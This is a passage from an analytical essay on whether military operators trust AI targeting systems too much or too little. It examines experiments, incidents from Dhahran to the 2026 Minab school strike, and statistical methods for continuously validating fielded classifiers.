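These results suggest that soldiers' distrust of AI may be a bigger problem than the excessive trust that armed forces worry about. The cadets at West Point seldom followed wrong advice, the Israeli personnel were warier of AI than of human analysts, and the Australians gave the labels little weight. If soldiers start out this sceptical, a system that loses accuracy may do little damage because few of them were following it closely. The greater loss would come from the correct advice they ignored before its accuracy fell.

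Ignoring correct advice can also kill people. The Australian cadets did worst when the person on the screen held an oddly shaped camera and the wrong decision was to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate that, in clear footage of a person in military clothing, cadets decided correctly about 94 per cent of the time when the person held a rifle but only 32 per cent of the time when the person held the camera. A correct label could have warned them, but labels made no significant difference to the results. The researchers also describe the cadets as hesitant to fire, which is hard to reconcile with the 32 per cent estimate. In a real case, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

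Under-reliance may also get too little attention. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were equally bad. An officer who strikes a school because of a wrong label can expect an investigation, but one who dismisses a correct warning about an ambush may never learn it was correct, because units seldom check the labels they reject.

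The arithmetic can support this case too. In the earlier camouflage example, the operator alone was right 80 per cent of the time and the system 92 per cent, until its accuracy fell to 65. An operator who always ignores the system loses 12 right answers in every 100 while it is working well, whereas one who always follows it loses 15 in every 100 after the fall. Always ignoring the system therefore loses more right answers overall, unless it spends more than 44 per cent of its time in the worse state.

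But this treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that striking a harmless vehicle is nine times as bad as missing a hostile one. At first, 92 of every 100 "hostile" labels are right. Then most of the enemy's vehicles leave the area, and only 60 of every 100 labels are right. The harm per 100 "hostile" labels changes as follows.

| | Strike on every label | Never strike |
|---|---|---|
| 92 labels right | 8 × 9 = 72 | 92 |
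| 60 labels right | 40 × 9 = 360 | 60 |

Following the system saves 20 units of harm in the good period but adds 300 in the bad one. Always following it becomes the worse habit once more than about 6 per cent of the labels come from the bad period, or roughly three weeks' worth in a year. Which danger is larger therefore depends heavily on how much harm the errors do and how long the falls in accuracy last. Experiments on soldiers' willingness to take advice cannot determine either.

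### What short experiments leave out

The experiments also gave participants little chance to become complacent. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, including the questions about AI. In Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, and only when people had other tasks to do. The cadets judged one aeroplane at a time and had nothing else to watch.

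The participants also had no long record of good advice to make them complacent. The adviser in the West Point survey was right only about half the time. The Australian labels were also wrong as often as they were right, so the cadets who ignored them were relying on them about as much as they deserved. The experiments don't show whether the same cadets would ignore a classifier that had been right 95 times in 100 for two months, which is what matters for premise 3.

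Participants in the aeroplane surveys also answered before they saw the advice. Answering first may have made them more sceptical, as it seemed to in the face-matching experiment. Analysts using Maven, by contrast, see the image with the mark already on it.

War is also faster. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, partly thanks to AI. That is one every 86 seconds on average across the whole force. Oliverio (2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to check it. Shereshevsky thinks the fear of automation bias lacks evidence and is more worried by the scale, which he or she illustrates by contrasting a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day.

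Even sceptical analysts accept more wrong labels when there are more of them. Suppose a headquarters reviews 1,000 labels a day and its analysts accept 8 per cent of the wrong ones, close to the rate at which cadets followed wrong advice. If 50 labels are wrong, the analysts accept four of them. If new decoys raise the number of wrong labels to 400, they accept 32, although they are as careful as before. Under time pressure, the 8 per cent rate would probably rise too.

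Soldiers' careers also don't depend on their survey answers. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for completing the survey, whatever answers they gave. An officer whose superiors want more targets has a reason to approve doubtful ones. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* discusses reports that human checks there lasted less than a minute, and suggests that pressure to approve large numbers of targets contributed, along with automation bias and fatigue. Kahn and colleagues write that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A soldier who followed them would over-rely on the system even without a personal bias towards machines.

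The accounts from Gaza are disputed. According to Serhan (2024), in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare*, Israeli officers have said they sometimes deferred to programs that suggest targets. The Israeli military maintains that highly trained people make the decisions, according to the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the practice reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. Quick approvals would not prove over-reliance, since they can be correct.

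These objections weaken the case that soldiers rely on AI too little, but they don't prove that soldiers rely on it too much. They give good reasons to expect soldiers to follow a system more in combat than in a survey, but they don't measure how much more.

### No hidden fall in accuracy

Premise 3 is about what happens when a system gets worse and nobody tells its operators. Horowitz and Kahn, Kahn and colleagues, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues did not test this. They mixed right and wrong advice at random throughout and never changed the adviser's accuracy partway through without notice, so participants had no period of reliable advice to get used to. *Black Box Warfare*, as Shereshevsky describes it, did not test this either, since it compared human with AI intelligence and less detail with more.

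Other research on military personnel has examined trust instead of reliance. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to find out what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey that varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technologies, including their use and oversight, to see which made service members more willing to work with them. Such surveys could help predict whether soldiers will accept a new system, but they do not show how soldiers respond when a familiar one starts to fail.

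The chess experiment with civilians is still the closest evidence on how people respond to a hidden fall in accuracy. The results from soldiers suggest that some would rely on AI less at first than the chess players did, and so would have less reliance to unlearn. They do not show how quickly soldiers would notice the fall, or whether months of good results beforehand would make them as trusting as anyone else.

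To test this directly, researchers could give trained analysts a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time, let them use it for several weeks alongside their other duties, and then lower its accuracy to 60 per cent for half of them without saying so. The other half would keep the accurate classifier, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the drop from that of tiredness or boredom. They would mainly measure the share of wrong labels that analysts accepted and how long analysts took to change their habits. Feedback would have to be as late and as patchy as it is in the field, because few units in war learn the truth after every label.

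## Incidents tested against the definition

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence of how soldiers respond to a hidden fall in accuracy comes from real incidents. In a full example, the system's performance had fallen since testing, its operators did not know, and they relied on it more than its accuracy justified. Many accidents that involve a machine and a terrible decision do not meet all three conditions.

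### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Six Patriot batteries protected the area. Alpha Battery, the one responsible for the air base, was running but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to the way the software measured time.

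When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the software predicts where the missile will be a moment later and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The system treats any object inside the gate as a Scud and tracks it, and ignores anything outside. The prediction depends on the target's speed and the time, so a timing error puts the gate in the wrong place.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could store only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tick. There are 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours, so by then the error was

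3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. The GAO calculated how the error grew:

| Hours running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, a Scud would fall outside the Patriot's range gate, and the system could no longer track it. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

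This was conventional software that followed rules programmers had written by hand, rather than learning from data. Its error could therefore be calculated in advance, whereas nobody can calculate how a classifier will respond to a decoy that was not in its training data.

Whether performance had "fallen since testing" is less simple than the table suggests, because the flaw was in the software from the start. The Army had designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and expected each battery to move after a few hours. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place, ran for days and faced missiles at five times the speed of sound. The gate's shift grows with both running time and target speed, so the flaw hardly mattered in the intended use but became serious in Saudi Arabia, which counts as performance drift. But an endurance test could have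 revealed the problem beforehand, and the Army ran one only after the attack.

Two weeks earlier, on 11 February, the Army office in Alabama that managed Patriot's software had received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials knew that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Because the shift is proportional to time, the limit was 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. They did not calculate this limit because they assumed that other units never ran their batteries for eight hours or more.

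They wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. Alpha Battery's final run began at about the same time, so a message giving the 20-hour figure could have reached the crew in time to act on it. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The GAO does not say whether Alpha Battery's crew read the message. If they did, they knew that accuracy could fall but had no way to tell that their own system was far past the point of failure. Restarting the computer regularly would have been much better than leaving it on. A restart reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds, so restarting every eight hours would have taken up at most 0.3 per cent of the battery's running time. The crew therefore over-relied on the system, although there is no evidence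 that they were complacent. They made an error of omission, and the system showed no target for them to question.

The fall in accuracy was discovered only because Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their batteries. US commanders also had recorders but decided not to use them for fear of causing a shutdown.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the invasion of Iraq 12 years later, Patriot made the opposite error and misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. On 23 March 2003 a US battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

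A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had poor information about what else was in the air.

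Both inquiries into Patriot's performance describe old weaknesses, not software that had become worse. The British board thought the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in training exercises too.

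However, the mix of objects in the sky was very different from the one the Army had prepared for, which is the label shift described earlier. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one flight in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

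The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may well not have known of this danger. The British board found that their training had focused on generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. According to the Defense Science Board, the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust largely automatic software, a sensible policy for a heavy missile attack that did not come. But the loss of the Tornado was public knowledge by 2 April, so the danger was no longer hidden when a Patriot missile killed another friendly pilot that day.

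It is harder to say whether the first crew relied on the system too much. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if a real anti-radiation missile had been coming, waiting could have killed them. If they considered shooting down a friendly aircraft as bad as being hit by a missile, they should have fired only if the alarm was more likely than not to be right. Nine of the 13 alarms were real, which meets that standard. However, all nine were for ballistic missiles, and an alarm about an anti-radiation missile probably deserved much less trust. The crew had no figures they could use to work this out. If they did rely on the system too much, it was largely because of the rules and training the Army had given them.

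### USS Vincennes, 1988

The US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The case is often used as the standard example of under-reliance, and Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected a correct identification.

The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian code. Members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. They misread or ignored data from which they could have recognised an airliner, but Aegis had not labelled the aircraft as one, so they had no such label to reject.

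The investigation attributed this partly to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. O'Connor (2026) likewise writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later inquiries blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The ship's design also made it harder to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Its large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive figures on a small screen.

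One of the crew's reasons for suspecting an F-14 also came from their equipment. An operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had left. The crew gave this signal too much weight and the altitude too little, so a general instruction to trust the equipment more or less might not have helped them.

Aegis had not become less accurate, so this case is not an example of drift. It still shows a risk of responding to drift by telling crews to be more sceptical of their system's readings, because that advice would have made it even easier for this crew to dismiss the correct altitude.

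### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and notes that an Iranian prosecutor lowered the official death toll from 168 to 156 in April. Twenty-five senators cited reports of at least 175 deaths in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026).

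The building had once been part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been a school for more than a decade, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). A US official told AP that one analyst had recognised it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets did not know. According to press reports described in the senators' letter, the analyst had noted this in a digital tool that was not connected to the main targeting database, and colleagues later reviewed the site several times without updating the database. Two sources told CNN that US Central Command then produced coordinates from the outdated information (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

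Accounts differ on what part AI played in the strike on the school. O'Connor writes that media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Klare summarises a preliminary assessment by Central Command in which the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But Klare also cites a New York Times report in which officials called the strike "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

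The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* say the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas a fixed base like this one would probably have come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades. They say human reviewers would also have looked at the targets in the last day or two before the strike. These sources know the process well, but they are mostly describing how it normally works, and their account does not establish what the reviewers did in this case. The Washington Post (2026) also found that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

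The two explanations are compatible. A human failure could have left the school on an old list, and staff could then have given it too little attention because software had put it in a neat, ranked set of targets. Over-reliance on AI would explain why nobody caught the mistake, even if AI did not cause it. To settle this, investigators would have to establish what the software showed reviewers about the school and whether anyone took its output to mean that the target had been checked again. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the claim of over-reliance on AI remains second-hand.

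The evidence about the database is much better. Its entry for the building was correct until the building became a school. This resembles drift, because a change in the world made an unchanged answer wrong. But no public source gives the accuracy of any AI model involved or suggests that accuracy had fallen.

The target developers did not know about the school, but their superiors had reason to doubt the target list as a whole. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two sources said they did so for "expediency".

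Rechecking the target entries would have taken a lot of work, but it was feasible. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare an entry with recent satellite pictures and public maps. Checking 1,000 targets, about as many as US forces struck in the first 24 hours, would take 500 hours. Thirteen analysts could do that in a working week, and the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

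Commanders therefore relied on the database more than they should have. They had lost another safeguard. Wes Bryant, a former official, told the Associated Press that cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection office had stopped its work updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Those lists were already out of date, so an update might not have included this school in time.

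Additional automated checks might have prevented the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports a proposal for software that would compare targets with services such as Google Maps and flag doubtful sites for a person to review. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), Central Command has since had Maven changed to flag such inconsistencies, but Maven cannot correct the underlying databases itself.

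Minab is weak evidence that soldiers trust AI too much and stronger evidence against premise 5. If the reports are right, people with the power to act on a warning received it and went ahead anyway.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

That spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed in September that the claim was false. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026).

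US forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation after officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot confused two similar pieces of equipment, as a person might have, or made a much stranger mistake.

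This was probably not drift, because no account suggests that the chatbot was once good at reading manifests and then got worse. It may always have been unreliable at this task, or nobody may have tested it. An update could have made it worse, but showing that would require giving the old and new versions the same manifests and comparing their answers.

This incident looks like over-reliance. An analyst who got a surprising answer about nuclear equipment could have asked a specialist before sending it on. Nuclear parts are so rare in ordinary cargo that even a good system's warnings about them may often be false, as with Patriot's alarms.

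If the report did not mention the chatbot, the officers who received it could not have adjusted their trust in AI, because they would not have known they were relying on any. They would have judged the report by the reputation of the command that sent it. Researchers can easily miss this problem in experiments, where participants always know which advice comes from a machine.

The mistake was discovered before anyone boarded the ship. A cargo ship moves slowly enough to allow time for a check, but the Patriot crew had only one minute to decide.

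### How far the cases fit

| Incident | Had performance fallen? | Were operators unaware? | Did they rely too much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | Yes, as running time grew | Yes, of how far it had fallen | Yes |
| Patriot shootdowns | No sign of it, but false alarms made up a larger share | Probably in the first case, less so in the second | Probably |
| Vincennes | No | No fall to notice | No, they ignored correct data |
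| Minab | The data had become outdated; no evidence about an AI model | Target developers were, commanders had warnings | On the data, yes; on AI, disputed |
| Chinese ship | No evidence of it | No known fall to notice | Yes, at first |

Of the five cases, only Dhahran fully fits the definition, and it involved neither AI nor an enemy who had changed tactics to defeat the software. None shows an AI model losing accuracy to a new enemy tactic while its operators carried on as before. The cases show that each part of the problem can occur, but they cannot show how often all the parts occur together in AI systems.

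The publicly known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Four of the five incidents killed soldiers, allied aircrew or large numbers of civilians, and the fifth became known through a leak. If a classifier led a crew to waste missiles on rubber decoy launchers, the mistake would kill no one and probably lead to no public inquiry. The army that was fooled would have little reason to disclose the mistake, and the enemy would prefer to stay quiet and keep using the decoys. The incidents that would best test premises 1 to 3 are therefore among the least likely to become known.

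Secrecy also hides the facts of well-known incidents. The Navy released its report on the Vincennes within seven weeks, and the GAO published its findings on Dhahran in less than a year. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its investigation of Minab almost nine months after the strike. An investigator had submitted a version in April, according to members of Congress.

Even within the US military, few people could learn from the strike. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what those involved had told investigators, although the information could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation had replaced that review, and that the delay came from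 having to examine failures going back years.

Secrecy can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Analysts may reject wrong labels every day without anyone outside hearing of it, and the Chinese ship might have remained one of those unknown successes if nobody had talked to CNN. If 1 per cent of the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign were mistakes, that would be 130 mistaken strikes. Nobody outside the military can say whether the real number is higher or lower, or how many of the mistakes involved an operator accepting a machine's wrong answer. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

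## Continuous validation: measuring a system after it is fielded

Premise 4 is that continuous validation can detect a fall in accuracy in time. This can be demanding because the fix must also arrive in time. Israeli recorders revealed Patriot's timing fault two weeks before the Scud hit the barracks at Dhahran, but the corrected software arrived the day after the strike.

### How it differs from other checks

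An acceptance test takes place once, before fielding, with the examples the buyer has at that point. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, explain that testers have traditionally assumed that a system stays much the same afterwards or wears out slowly. An AI system can change faster because developers update it and enemy tactics come to differ from those in its training data.

Tests may cover only a small part of what a system encounters in war. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's tests of Patriot against aircraft consisted of a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that had not appeared in any test.

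Verification checks that developers built a system to its specification. If the specification requires the launcher software to reach 95 per cent accuracy on an agreed set of pictures, the software can still pass after the enemy starts using decoys. Validation checks whether the system is good enough for the job the crew now gives it.

Monitoring means watching signals such as the number of labels per day or the average confidence score. It is easy to run continuously, but those signals may stay steady while accuracy falls. Retraining cannot replace validation, because it may make the model better or worse and the retrained model needs to be validated too.

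"Continuous validation" here means checking a system that is already in service, as it does in the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It is unrelated to the "validation dataset" that developers use to adjust a model's settings during training. The guidebook explains that a single test is not enough because engineers have no theory that predicts how a machine-learning model will behave between the conditions they tested, so they cannot safely extend the results to new ones.

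### One cycle

Suppose the artillery unit decides to validate its launcher software. It first writes down the conditions in which it considers the software valid, including the types of target, the camera, the terrain, the season and the software version. It also sets the performance it needs. If striking a harmless object is nine times as bad as missing a launcher, more than 90 per cent of the "launcher" labels must be right before the crew can strike on a label alone.

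The unit then logs every picture the software receives, including those in which it finds nothing, along with every label and confidence score it produces and what the operator did next. The operator's action matters because when the software labels a decoy as a real target, the mistake wastes a missile only if the operator accepts the label. With records like these, the US military might have been able to say whether an algorithm had picked the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

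Next, someone has to find out what a sample of the objects really were, using a second drone, a later satellite pass or troops who reach the site. The unit should choose the sample at random. Whoever checks the objects should not see the software's label, or automation bias may distort the ground truth.

The sample has to include labels that operators rejected and objects that the software never labelled. In the earlier example of the painted trucks, the software labelled 130 of 1,000 objects "hostile" and did not label the other 870. Suppose the unit checks half of the labelled objects and a tenth of the others, and finds 45 hostile vehicles in the first group and 11 in the second. Scaled up, that makes 90 hostile vehicles found and 110 missed, so the software's sensitivity is about 45 per cent. Because this estimate rests on only 11 missed vehicles, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere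 between 30 and 60 per cent, but it is clearly far below the original 90 per cent.

The unit, or more likely a test team behind the lines, also tests the software on newly captured threat data, such as the first photographs of a new decoy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) describes an independent test set that testers keep from the developers and enlarge over time, and that includes some examples unlike the training data. Developers will want the same photographs for retraining. If the army has 40 pictures of the new decoy and holds back ten for testing, and the retrained software identifies nine of those correctly, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent.

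The team then compares the results with a threshold. Guan and colleagues express the usual threshold as a baseline score minus a margin that the team sets in advance. A commander who sets the margin during an offensive, after seeing the results, may be tempted to choose one that lets the software pass.

If the software fails, the commander can restrict it, have it repaired or withdraw it. For example, the commander might let it search for launchers but require a second source before any strike. The manual also calls for the ability to return to an earlier version. Doing so helps after a faulty update, but not against new decoys, which would probably fool the earlier version too.

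Many organisations have still not settled how to do continuous validation. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, records repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on methods. Most of the steps are old ideas from quality control, though, and the statistics are well understood.

### A running score

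The earlier calculation, in which a unit needed 69 checked cases to detect a fall from 90 to 80 per cent, assumed that all the cases came from after the fall. In practice the unit doesn't know when the fall happened. A cumulative-sum test works without that knowledge by updating a running score after every check.

The score starts at zero. Each error raises it by the logarithm of how much more likely an error is at 80 per cent accuracy than at 90, and each correct label changes it in the same way:

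error: ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.69

correct label: ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12

The score cannot drop below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 3. After a single error, six correct labels in a row bring it back to zero. Five errors in eight checks are enough to set off the alarm. Because the score stops at zero, a long good record cannot hide a recent decline, which it could do when the crew averaged all its experience.

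If the software is still right 90 per cent of the time, the score tends to drift down. At 80 per cent, it rises on average by

0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 ≈ 0.044

per case, so it takes very roughly 3/0.044 ≈ 68 cases to reach the alarm. This division is somewhat pessimistic because it ignores the floor at zero. Working through all the possible sequences from a score of zero gives an average of about 53 cases.

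A unit more worried about a large fall in accuracy can tune the test to 70 per cent. Each error then adds 1.10 to the score and each correct label subtracts 0.25, so by the same division a fall to 70 per cent sets off the alarm after about 20 cases. But if accuracy falls only to 80 per cent, the score rises by less than 0.02 a case, and the unit may wait a long time for an alarm.

Lowering the alarm threshold also speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. The table gives averages for the test tuned to 80 per cent.

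| Alarm sounds at | Checks until a false alarm, if accuracy is still 90% | Checks to detect a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 630 | 53 |
| 2 | about 184 | 32 |
| 1 | about 38 | 13 |

At three checks a week, a threshold of 3 gives about one false alarm in four years but takes 18 weeks to detect the fall in accuracy. A threshold of 1 detects it in about a month but gives a false alarm about every three months. The better choice depends on what happens after an alarm. The unit can tolerate quite a few false alarms if each one only prompts it to check 20 more labels that week, but far fewer if the commander withdraws the software each time.

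The test also assumes that the ground truth is right. If the people who check the objects are wrong 5 per cent of the time, software that is 90 per cent accurate will appear to make errors in 14 per cent of cases (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05). At that rate the score hardly drifts down, and false alarms are several times as frequent. The unit should therefore measure its baseline with the same checkers it will use later.

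### Validating again after an update

An update can improve a model overall but make it worse where a particular unit is fighting. For example, developers might retrain a drone's software on zebra-striped trucks, then compare the old and new versions on 100 pictures of striped trucks and 300 of plain ones.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Striped trucks recognised | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
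| Plain trucks recognised | 285 of 300 | 255 of 300 |
| All trucks recognised | 81% | 86% |

The new version has the better total, but in a district where only one truck in ten has stripes, the old version would recognise 89.5 per cent of the trucks and the new one 85.5 per cent. A unit in that district should keep the old version for now, and the developers should find out why the new version does worse on plain trucks. The test team should therefore keep the old pictures in its test set and report the results for each type of truck.

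According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, the data and the revised model may need to be validated again, depending on what the developers changed. The military therefore has to keep and fund test teams and equipment that it would normally scale back or shut down after fielding.

Frequent updates also leave little time to gather field evidence on any one version. On Maven's 90-day development cycle, a unit making three checks a week would collect about 39 cases before the next release, fewer than the 53 it needs on average to detect a fall from 90 to 80 per cent. The unit could carry the score over from one version to the next, which would show whether the service as a whole was getting worse, but it might not know which version caused the decline.

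The problem is more acute with chatbots. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5 per cent of the time. The new answers were not necessarily worse, but a unit that had validated the earlier ones could not assume that its results still applied.

US military policy now favours replacing models quickly. A 2026 memo from the US Department of War, the renamed Department of Defense, calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. Three field checks a week would yield only 13 cases in that time, while a team could run a stored set of several thousand questions. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit invited proposals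 for software to connect models to such tests and measure the models' performance continuously.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that generative models have made it obsolete to test a system once and deploy it forever. They think a 30-day limit could defeat its own purpose, since operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has documented, and then work around it. The opposite risk is that slow testing leaves soldiers with a worse model for months. A set of stored test cases prepared before the new model comes out reduces both risks, as long as the cases reflect the work operators give the model.

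### Working without ground truth

Every method described so far needs someone to find out what the objects really were. This is particularly hard for radar, because the targets don't cooperate and confirming what caused an echo may take later analysis or several other sources. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to detect a decline in accuracy from the system's inputs and outputs alone.

The simplest method is to compare recent inputs with those from the test period. A program could track how many pictures contain snow, for example, or how bright they are, and raise an alarm when the difference passes a set limit. This can show that conditions have changed, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the literature, points out that such changes may not affect the model's performance. A new camera could set off the alarm every day even if the classifier handles its pictures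 well.

Engineers can also count how often the software flags a picture as unlike its training data. If a flag set to mark 1 per cent of ordinary test pictures starts to mark 8 per cent of pictures in the field, something has changed, and an analyst can start looking for the cause in the flagged pictures. The flag would probably still miss good decoys.

Other methods test whether a model's answers are consistent. In metamorphic testing, engineers change a picture in a way that should not affect the answer, such as mirroring it, and check whether the label stays the same. In differential testing, they give the same picture to similar programs and look for disagreements. The Department of Defense's guidebook suggests both for cases where ground truth is missing. These tests can expose a fragile model, but they can miss consistent errors, such as labeling a decoy as a launcher in both the original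 picture and its mirror image.

Estimating accuracy itself is more ambitious. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, but this would have been off by about 65 percentage points for the experimental Air Force program, which was 90 per cent confident and right about 25 per cent of the time.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a better way to estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of its labelled test pictures. Engineers find the confidence score that 90 per cent of those pictures exceed, say 0.7. If only 75 per cent of new pictures score above 0.7, they estimate that accuracy has fallen to 75 per cent. The method requires the link between low scores and errors to stay the same, but the scores don't have to be true probabilities.

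On several standard image and text datasets, this method's estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. Errors were much larger when the new images showed unfamiliar varieties of a familiar class, which in a military setting might be a new model of truck. On four datasets of this kind, the average error of the method's best version ranged from about 7 to 18 points.

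### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for every change. For example, the drone could take identical pictures on two battlefields, and the software could give them identical labels, even though 95 of 100 "launchers" are real on the first battlefield and only 60 are real on the second, where the rest are perfect decoys. Any method that uses only the pictures, the labels and the old test data must give the same estimate for both, so it will be wrong by at least 17.5 percentage points on one of them.

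To estimate accuracy correctly under new conditions, engineers need an assumption that determines P(Y | X), the probability of each identity given the picture, under those conditions. One common assumption is that this probability has not changed and only the mix of pictures has. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how engineers can then give more weight to test results from old pictures that resemble the new ones. If nine-tenths of the new pictures show forest and the rest show desert, the classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time over desert and 55 per cent over forest has an expected accuracy of 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 55 = 59 per cent. This estimate is useful before a unit moves, but it is wrong if the enemy in the new forest has better camouflage.

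Another common assumption is label shift, where the share of hostile objects changes but their appearance does not. Under this assumption, the unit can work out the new share, and how many "hostile" labels are wrong, without checking any objects. The earlier classifier labelled 90 per cent of hostile objects and 5 per cent of harmless ones as hostile. If it now labels about 93 in every 1,000 objects as hostile, then about 5 per cent of all objects must be hostile, and roughly half of the "hostile" labels must be wrong.

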